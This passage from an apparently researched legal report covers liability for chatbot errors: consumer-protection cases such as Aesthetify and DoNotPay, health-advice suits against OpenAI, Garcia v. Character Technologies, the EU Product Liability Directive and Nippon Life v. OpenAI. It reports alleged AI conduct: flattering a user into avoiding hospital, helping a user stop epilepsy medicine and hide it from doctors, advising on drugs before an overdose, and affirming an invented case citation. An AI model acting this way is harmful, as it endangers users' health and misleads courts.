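The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims and to pay the €260 with interest. Each further violation can cost the company up to €250,000 if it is at fault. The repair did not prevent the order, because German courts presume that a business will repeat a violation until it signs an undertaking to stop, with a penalty for breach. No patient was a party to the case or received any money.

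The court gave Aesthetify permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper wrote in the same month that the case "remains on appeal", but permission to appeal does not mean that Aesthetify had filed one. The deadline should have passed by mid-November, and by early December no one had reported that the Federal Court of Justice had received an appeal. Either the ruling is now final or an unreported appeal is pending.

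### False claims about how good a chatbot is

A company can also mislead people about the chatbot itself, by advertising it as more reliable than it is. These cases are easier for regulators in one respect, because the company cannot blame the AI for an advertisement its own staff wrote.

The American company DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check its documents and advice. In January 2025 the FTC voted 5–0 for a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company settled without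 admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The FTC did not have to show that any particular document was wrong. Under American law, a business needs evidence for a factual advertising claim before making it, so a lack of testing can itself be a violation. This spares the agency the hardest parts of an individual lawsuit. It also means that a subscriber who lost a court case because of a bad document might get back part of a subscription fee under the order, but not the value of the case.

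Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' care and drafts clinical notes. It advertised that its rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations were both below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported.

Pieces paid nothing under its 2024 settlement. For five years, unless it gets the settlement cancelled earlier, the company must disclose what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation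 of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

A severe error rate of one in 100,000 is hard to establish. If a company checks n randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe error, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support its claim, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces used a second AI to flag summaries that might contain severe errors, and a physician then reviewed those. This makes checking much cheaper, but every severe error the second AI misses is left out of the published rate.

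### How American law applies to generated advice

Gillis and colleagues describe the federal tests and suggest how they might apply when a language model invents something. A practice is deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead consumers, their interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances, and the point is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they do. A chatbot's false answer about a refund policy easily meets this definition. DLA Piper found no American decision on such a case as of June 2026.

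Companies will answer that they warned users on screen that the assistant can make mistakes. Gillis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the FTC holds that standard disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. They cite a 2022 ruling against FleetCor, which had advertised savings on each gallon of fuel and put the conditions in tiny print. The comparison is imperfect, since the notice under ChatGPT's text box is short and legible, unlike FleetCor's conditions. The comparison fits better when a company advertises an assistant for serious work and puts the warning in its terms of service, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

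A practice can also be unfair without deceiving anyone. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must not be able to reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Inland Fireworks would have trouble meeting the second condition because it could have looked up the address.

The third condition depends on which benefits count. If everything people gain from ChatGPT counts, almost no wrong answer could make it unfair. Gillis and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with lending algorithms, count only the benefits that the specific practice needs to achieve its purpose. For an assistant, that practice might be giving out filing addresses without looking them up. In the earlier example, a ten-cent lookup prevented 90 cents of expected loss per question, so under this approach, leaving it out would be unfair to users who could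 not have checked the address themselves.

Providers of consumer financial products must also avoid "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on them. Gillis and colleagues give as examples a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms and a tax program's chatbot that makes up deductions. However, three weeks into President Trump's second term, the federal agency responsible, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, ordered its staff to stop investigating. State attorneys general can enforce the same federal rules.

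Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but they can generally recover money under state consumer protection statutes. However, 21 states exempt insurance companies from these statutes, 14 exempt utilities and 7 exempt most lenders. In the states that exempt insurers, a customer misled by an insurer's chatbot would need another kind of claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

### Fines and compensation in other countries

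| Place | Who enforces the rules | Largest fines | Can a misled consumer recover money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National authorities and consumer organisations | At least 4% of turnover as the maximum in coordinated cross-border cases | Yes, on conditions that each country sets; Germany requires fault |
| United Kingdom | Competition and Markets Authority and others | 10% of worldwide turnover | Yes, from a trader they bought from; a careful trader can avoid damages |
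| Australia | Competition and Consumer Commission and state regulators | Can exceed A$50 million | Yes, without proving carelessness |
| India | Central Consumer Protection Authority | 1 million rupees for a misleading advertisement, 5 million for a repeat | Yes, through consumer commissions, but not for a free service |

Since 2022, European Union law has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation. Germany's version covers only intentional or negligent violations. An Aesthetify patient who booked a treatment because of the chatbot's answer would therefore have to prove carelessness, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not have to do. The Hamm judges' view that a careful company would have foreseen the problem would help the patient considerably.

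Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine businesses without going to court first. This power covers misleading practices by AI as well as by people (Ashurst's *Free agent?*). The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses, "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". According to Pinsent Masons, this includes agents supplied by another company, and businesses should also tell customers when they are using AI. The guidance is not legally binding (RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026)), but the legislation behind it is.

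The CMA can also order a business to compensate its customers. Since 2014, British consumers have had their own right to redress if a trader's misleading statement was a significant factor in their decision to buy from it. Depending on the case, they can cancel the contract, get a discount or claim damages. The trader does not owe damages if it proves that the statement was due to a mistake or another cause outside its control and that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

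If an airline's chatbot wrongly told a British woman pregnant with twins that she could fly, the airline would therefore have to prove that it had been careful. If ChatGPT had misled her, this right would not help, because she bought the ticket from the airline and the answer had not persuaded her to buy anything from OpenAI. She would need to show that OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT had misled her into subscribing, and even then she might recover little more than the price of her subscription.

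Inland Fireworks may have its best claim under Australian law, which is more generous to claimants. The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade or commerce, protects businesses as well as consumers, and allows damages for loss the conduct caused. Inland Fireworks would not have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care or had been careless. A contract cannot exclude this liability outright, though it is less settled whether OpenAI could rely on its cap to limit it.

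OpenAI might argue that it only passes on information. Google won with a similar argument in Australia's High Court in 2013, over misleading advertisements in its search results, because users would have understood that the advertisers had made the claims. But ChatGPT made up the email address, so OpenAI could not attribute it to a third party. It could argue more convincingly that a reasonable user who had seen its warnings would not have taken the address as certain. A court could also reduce the damages because Inland Fireworks did not check the address, and Inland Fireworks would still have to show what its lost hearing was worth.

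In India, a chatbot's false information about a refund policy could count as a deficient service under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, according to Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*. A consumer commission could then award compensation. But the act does not cover free services, so it may exclude anyone using the free version of an assistant. Its product liability rules don't cover purely economic loss. Kumar and colleagues knew of no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts as of August 2026, and suggest that authorities lack technical capacity and consumers don't know their rights.

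### Whether one wrong answer should be enough

One objection is that the law punishes a company for using a statistical system at all, even one that makes fewer mistakes than its employees. A language model that answers thousands of questions will sometimes be wrong, however carefully the company tests it. If a chatbot misleads one customer in every 10,000 conversations and has 50,000 conversations a year, the company would commit about five violations a year. A regulator or competitor could find one by questioning the chatbot until it gives a misleading answer, whereas nobody can ask a shop assistant the same question 10,000 times.

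In 2015 the EU's highest court rejected part of this objection in a case about a human mistake. A Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation to that date and had to pay about a month's extra fees. The company argued that one clerical error was not a commercial practice. The court held that it could be, even though the error was unintentional and affected only one customer, who could have found the right date himself. Otherwise each misled customer would have to prove that the company had misled others too, and customers rarely have that information.

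The consequences in Hamm were also mild. Aesthetify had to pay €260 plus legal costs for the first violation, and a future fine would require fault, so a company that had tested its chatbot and monitored it properly would have a defence. The errors did not look like a rare accident, since all three answers were false. However, the answers may not have been independent, because a model that has just made a claim tends to stay consistent with it. The company could have found the problem by asking its own chatbot an obvious question.

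This reply is strong when a chatbot answers a predictable question about the business that runs it, but weaker when the mistake is rare or the question is unusual. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. Regulators could address much of the objection by asking a chatbot the same question many times and acting on the error rate, since the company can run the same test before launch.

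Even a justified order can leave customers less well informed. Aesthetify's filter stops the chatbot from calling Rick and Nick specialists, but it also removes the word from truthful answers that say they are not specialists or that one of their colleagues is. The court required only that the false claims stop, and blocking the word was an easy way to comply.

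## Health answers and liability for defective products

People injured by a wrong answer don't face the special obstacles to recovering purely financial loss. They can also try a claim under product liability, the rules that make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Much of product liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, it applies only to products, and courts have usually refused to treat the advice in a book or newspaper as a product.

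### The suits against OpenAI

Several users and families sued OpenAI in California in 2026 over ChatGPT's advice about health or drugs. Their accounts are allegations, and none of the cases had reached trial by early December.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, filed his suit in San Francisco on 22 July. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in June 2024, mostly for geography, politics and Bible study. He had spent years looking for an explanation of his symptoms, and eventually uploaded his X-rays and lab results. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT recommended that he consult a healthcare provider. It allegedly stopped making such recommendations as the conversations became longer and more personal.

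In June 2025 Winters began having dizzy spells, one of them while preaching. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave", and he stayed at home. On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT told him that a tender groin was probably not dangerous, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He survived, but says he lost his career, his ministry and his home.

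Winters makes eight claims. Four cover defective design and failure to warn, with each fault argued once as strict liability and once as negligence. The others include practising medicine without a licence, unfair business practices and invasion of privacy, and one is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

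The medical evidence supports two accounts of what ChatGPT did wrong. Winters's doctors concluded that the embolism came from lack of movement, which suggests the recliner advice caused it. But they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. In that case he may already have been ill when ChatGPT recommended the recliner, and his better argument is that ChatGPT kept him from going to a hospital, where doctors could have found the clots in time. OpenAI can answer that paramedics examined him after the dizzy spell in church and told him he appeared stable.

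Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT helped her to taper off her anti-seizure medicine and hide this from her doctors (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026). She had been taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Her parents say that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also bring product liability claims. In 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week (The Straits Times, *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything*, 2026).

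The family's lawyers say the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy dies this way each year, including some who take their medicine, so the diagnosis doesn't prove that stopping the medicine killed her. Her parents must show that the change in dose more likely than not caused her death. American courts sometimes express this standard as a more than doubled risk. If stopping a medicine multiplies the risk of death by R, the probability that it caused a particular death is roughly (R − 1)/R, which exceeds 50% only if R is greater than 2. Frequent convulsive seizures raise the risk far more than that, so evidence that she had them after reducing the dose would help her parents considerably.

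In September a man alleged that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health problems, and that the advice led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). An earlier suit, filed in May, concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose. ChatGPT allegedly told him which drug to take next and used stored details of his drug use to personalise its suggestions. His family cites a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

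OpenAI called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. It also said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. Those improvements are no defence to a claim over an earlier injury. In California, a claimant can use later improvements as evidence in a strict liability case, though generally not to prove negligence.

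### Defective designs and missing warnings

A kettle with a cracked handle has a manufacturing defect if the other kettles from the factory are sound. If every kettle has a handle that gets too hot to hold, the defect is in the design. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn users about a danger that it knew of or could have known of from the science of the time.

California has two tests for a design defect, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk–benefit test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Since a 1978 ruling, once a claimant shows under this second test that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits were greater. This is a large advantage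 for someone like Winters, who can't see how OpenAI trained its model.

Winters blames GPT-4o's sycophancy, its human-like manner, its memory of past conversations and the way it encouraged him to keep talking. He also says OpenAI should have made ChatGPT end conversations in a medical crisis, and points out that it could already refuse requests for song lyrics or instructions for making poison. OpenAI could reply that a request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than an embolism causing weeks of dizziness. But a safer design could have told anyone who reported repeated dizzy spells and crawling to the bathroom, as Winters did in June, to see a doctor that day, without needing to diagnose the cause.

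OpenAI also knew about the sycophancy. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering. Winters can use the withdrawal to show that OpenAI could change the behaviour he complains of, while OpenAI can say that it had already corrected the problem by June.

Winters's lawyers have so far made little use of the consumer-expectation test. In their main sentence about it, they say that a chatbot should not encourage delusions in a mental health crisis, which is not what happened to Winters. They seem to have adapted the text from earlier suits, because they also ask for damages that belong to a dead person's estate. They can amend the complaint, and they have a better argument. An ordinary user may expect ChatGPT to get some medical facts wrong, but probably doesn't expect it to praise him for staying away from hospital.

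On failure to warn, Winters argues that a small notice telling users to check important information was not enough. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes his allegation that, before his injury, OpenAI's documentation had acknowledged unresolved risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance." His lawyers also say OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for medical advice, which would make it hard for the company to call medical questions unforeseeable.

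Winters would find it hard to prove that a better warning would have changed what he did, because he had seen ChatGPT recommend doctors in 2024 and people around him were urging him to get help. He could answer that a warning from the assistant he trusted would have had more effect than one from his church. A California jury can also reduce damages in a strict liability case if the user was partly at fault.

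Even so, strict liability would remove one of OpenAI's main protections, its contractual cap on liability of $100 or a year's subscription fees. Since the 1960s, California courts have not allowed sellers to use contract terms to escape strict liability for injuring consumers. If ChatGPT is a product, the cap should not limit what OpenAI owes someone it injures.

### Whether a wrong answer is a product

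In December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen Zeitung* printed a tip to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish to the affected area for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone, for €4,400.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product, reasoning that the tip was a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. She could have relied on product liability if the ink had poisoned her, but for bad advice she had to use other rules, such as those on negligence.

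American judges reached a similar result in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, the 1991 case about the encyclopedia of mushrooms. They held that the publisher had no duty to check the book and that strict product liability did not apply to the ideas in it. They feared that strict liability would lead authors to keep useful information to themselves.

But the judges had to explain some earlier cases in which courts had treated printed information as a product. Jeppesen, an American company, published charts for landing by instruments. One of its charts for Las Vegas showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, although their scales differed by a factor of five. An airliner crashed there in 1964. In 1981 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the chart was defective, even though its printed figures were correct.

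Jeppesen lost again in 1985, over a crash in Alaska. This time its chart had accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure issued by the US government, but the court still held Jeppesen strictly liable. If courts treated AI answers like charts, a developer could not defend itself by proving that the model had accurately repeated a dangerous error from a medical website.

The judges in the mushroom case compared a chart to a compass, because a pilot uses it directly as a technical tool. They compared the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass, because its readers had to study and apply it themselves. On this view, an AI answer that explains what lamotrigine does resembles the encyclopedia. A schedule telling Bowen Wan how much to take each week would be closer to the chart, because she only had to follow it.

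The comparison with charts has two weaknesses. First, the horseradish tip was also an instruction that the reader only had to follow, yet she lost her case. Second, personal advice resembles a doctor's advice, which the law treats as a service for which a patient must prove negligence. As ChatGPT fits its advice more closely to one person, a mistake may become more dangerous, but the advice looks less like a mass-produced chart. The Hangzhou court classed a general-purpose assistant as a service.

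Claimants can avoid some of this by arguing that the product is the software, not the answer. OpenAI supplies the same software to millions of people, can test it before release and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. These are the usual reasons for making manufacturers strictly liable. Even the judges in the mushroom case suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

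The risk is that lawyers could then describe any bad sentence as a design defect, because a model's design affects everything it writes. That would erase the distinction between products and information, along with the protection for authors that the judges in 1991 were concerned to preserve. A workable compromise would require the claimant to identify a feature that is dangerous across many conversations. A tendency to agree with users who want to avoid hospital would qualify, as would a failure to respond at all to signs of an emergency, but one wrong fact about a rare drug would not.

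### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. He killed himself in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google for product liability, negligence and other wrongs.

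The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. She let most of it continue and held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". One defect Garcia alleged was that the app did not verify users' ages. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution.

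Because the case was at an early stage, Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. As a result, no appeal court reviewed Conway's view that the app was a product. Her view does not bind judges in California.

It still encouraged more claims. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, now represents Winters together with the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to its *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court filed an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), a coordinated proceeding that brought together suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The title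 is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Under Conway's approach, Winters could base a claim on ChatGPT's memory or its lack of an emergency response, since these are features of the software. The statement that he had dysautonomia is harder to separate from the ideas it expresses. Bowen Wan's parents may have more difficulty if they mainly complain about the schedule itself. They would do better to focus on the software helping a user with epilepsy stop her medicine without insisting that a doctor be involved.

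### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has settled part of this question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, even if customers only use it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The old rules continue to cover assistants already on the market, unless a later change is substantial enough to make one a new product.

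A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. A company that advertises an assistant for health questions therefore gives users reason to expect more of it.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

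1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
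3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
4. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. A developer could hardly use it for an ordinary hallucination, because hallucination is a well-known problem.

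The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a crisis like the one alleged in September could count. According to the directive's introduction, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

Suppose a self-employed translator in Lyon asks a newly released assistant about a swollen calf after a long flight. It tells her that she has strained a muscle, and a week later a blood clot reaches her lungs. Under the directive, she can claim for her injury and for the €600 she would have earned during a week in hospital, because that loss resulted from the injury. Her neighbour also loses €600, when he cancels a flight because the same assistant wrongly told him he could get a refund. He can't claim under the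 directive, even if he proves the same defect in the software, because his loss didn't result from an injury or damaged property. He would have to base his claim on a contract, consumer protection law or a national rule on negligence.

The translator's claim may also fail. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. A developer will argue that an AI answer is also information, and will cite the horseradish case. The translator can reply that an e-book reader displays whatever text an author wrote, whereas the assistant produced the dangerous answer itself. Her reading seems better, because producing answers is the assistant's main function. If the law treated AI systems as products but ignored their answers, it would protect users against little more than data loss. No court has decided the point, and member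 states' courts may disagree until the Court of Justice rules on it.

If she wins, the developer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability, because the directive prohibits such terms. A court can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring advice in the same conversation to see a doctor if the swelling got worse.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have given a little help to people who lost money by relying on an AI assistant. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It could have covered financial loss, as well as injuries and damaged property, wherever national law did. But it would not have created a duty of care over financial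 loss where none existed, and its disclosure rules would seldom have applied to an assistant answering a question about refunds. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

### Evidence on harm and benefit

A handful of lawsuits can't show whether health answers do more harm than good. People whom an assistant correctly sends to hospital don't sue, and neither do most people who lose a little time on a wrong answer.

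*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the public uses chatbots for medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

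When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and were better at naming conditions. In the conversations, users often left out important symptoms, or received a correct suggestion and didn't use it.

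Both sides in a lawsuit could use these results. A developer could say that users caused many of the errors by describing their symptoms badly. A claimant could reply that patients do this with doctors too, and that a good doctor asks questions. An assistant that answers before it has enough information has a design fault, and testing it only on complete descriptions would not reveal the fault.

The comparison with people who had no chatbot also matters for causation. If Winters would have searched the internet and stayed at home without ChatGPT, it did not cause his injury. But the experiment involved short conversations about imaginary patients, so it did not measure the effect of spending months with an assistant that remembers the user and agrees with him, which is what Winters alleges harmed him.

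Developers have since replaced all three of those models. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within one or two days.

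The 52% is worrying, but it comes from many versions of a small number of emergency cases, some of which the researchers chose because they were difficult, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Tech Justice Law overstates the findings when it tells the court that the service became less reliable at sending people to the emergency room as the crisis became more acute. The study's finding about crisis alerts was that suicidal users were more likely to see one if they had not described a specific method.

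Newer models do better on other tests. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-4o, the model Winters used, scored 32%, while GPT-5 scored 67% in August 2025. Winters's lawyers seem to be referring to this result when they complain that a newer model did not reach a "70% success rate". But the score is the share of available points, and an answer can lose points for an omission that would endanger nobody. HealthBench also grades only single replies, so it can't show whether real users would make better decisions with GPT-5 than Bean's participants did with GPT-4o.

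GPT-4o was more useful to people with medical training. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), co-written by OpenAI staff, covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to a GPT-4o tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. Clinicians can judge which symptoms to mention and reject bad suggestions, which someone alone at home often can't do.

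Benefits like these count in OpenAI's favour under California's risk–benefit test, but they don't decide the case, because a court can also compare GPT-4o's design with a safer one that was feasible at the time. If GPT-4o could have told people with repeated dizzy spells to see a doctor and still kept nearly all of its usefulness, its benefits to other users would not excuse the failure to do so. OpenAI would have a much stronger defence if the only way to protect Winters was to refuse every medical question, which is close to what he asks the court to order.

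## Legal and financial answers and the licensing of advisers

According to Law360, Bowen Wan's parents say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. An American insurer has accused OpenAI of practising law without one. Licensing laws mostly restrict personal advice, not general information. For example, anyone may write that a debt can become too old for a court to enforce. But telling a particular woman that her debt is too old, and that she should say so on the court's form, is personal advice, because it applies the rule to her facts and recommends what to do.

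The line between publishing legal guidance and applying it to someone's case can be very fine. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation in New York, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to help people sued over debts fill in a court form. In March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled that the state could require the volunteers to have a licence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he pointed out that Upsolve could still publish its whole training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defence. Unlicensed volunteers could not apply the guide to somebody's case. An AI assistant can cross that line in a single conversation if a user types in the date of a debt and the assistant applies the guidance to it.

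How much licensing matters depends on the jurisdiction. In England and Wales anyone may give legal advice, because the law reserves only certain work, such as conducting a court case, for authorised people. Illinois courts define the practice of law much more broadly, to include preparing court papers and advising clients on legal matters.

A licence shows that an adviser has met a standard of competence. It also gives the client a regulator to complain to and, in some professions, insurance that can pay for mistakes.

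| Adviser | Proof of competence | Regulator | Insurance against mistakes | Where a client can seek compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor, England and Wales | Exams and supervised work | Solicitors Regulation Authority | Compulsory, at least £2 million a claim | Legal Ombudsman, up to £50,000, or court |
| Lawyer, Illinois | Law degree, exam and character check | State disciplinary commission | Optional | Court; a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers |
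| Investment adviser, UK | Exams | Financial Conduct Authority | Compulsory | Financial Ombudsman, more than £400,000, or court |
| Investment adviser, US | Usually an exam | Federal or state securities regulator | Rarely compulsory | Court or arbitration |
| General-purpose assistant | None required | None for advice as such | None required | Court or arbitration, under the provider's terms |

Lawyers can owe large damages even for free advice. In a case the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1980, a woman had asked a lawyer whether she could sue over hospital treatment that left her husband paralysed. He told her he didn't think she had a case and charged her nothing. She relied on his answer until the deadline for suing had passed, and the court upheld an award of almost $650,000 against his firm. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) quotes the test from that case, which is whether a reasonable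 person would have relied on the advice in the circumstances.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, whose staff had disability insurance with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. In 2019 the insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it considered her no longer disabled, and she sued. Under a settlement in January 2024, she received a payment and gave up all further claims over the policy. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

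Most of the remaining details come from the insurer. In a complaint filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that, a year after the settlement, Dela Torre told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, meaning manipulating her into doubting her own judgement. ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

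ChatGPT then allegedly drafted a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen the full terms too late. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She filed 21 other motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena in that case.

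By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer lists 57 motions and other requests that she filed in that case over the following year. In one, she asked the court to make the insurer's lawyer prove he had been injured, after the judge had already granted him the extra time he wanted.

One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. The citation leads to unrelated cases, yet ChatGPT summarised the decision as real when Nippon Life asked about it. Nippon Life says the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and in ChatGPT. But the Illinois Supreme Court decided a *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real case.

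Nippon Life makes three claims. The first is tortious interference with a contract, or deliberately and unjustifiably inducing someone to break an agreement. Nippon Life says OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT. The second is abuse of process, the use of court procedures for an improper purpose. Nippon Life alleges that Dela Torre wanted revenge and that OpenAI helped by drafting her papers. The third is that OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence.

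The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal help and from practising law in Illinois.

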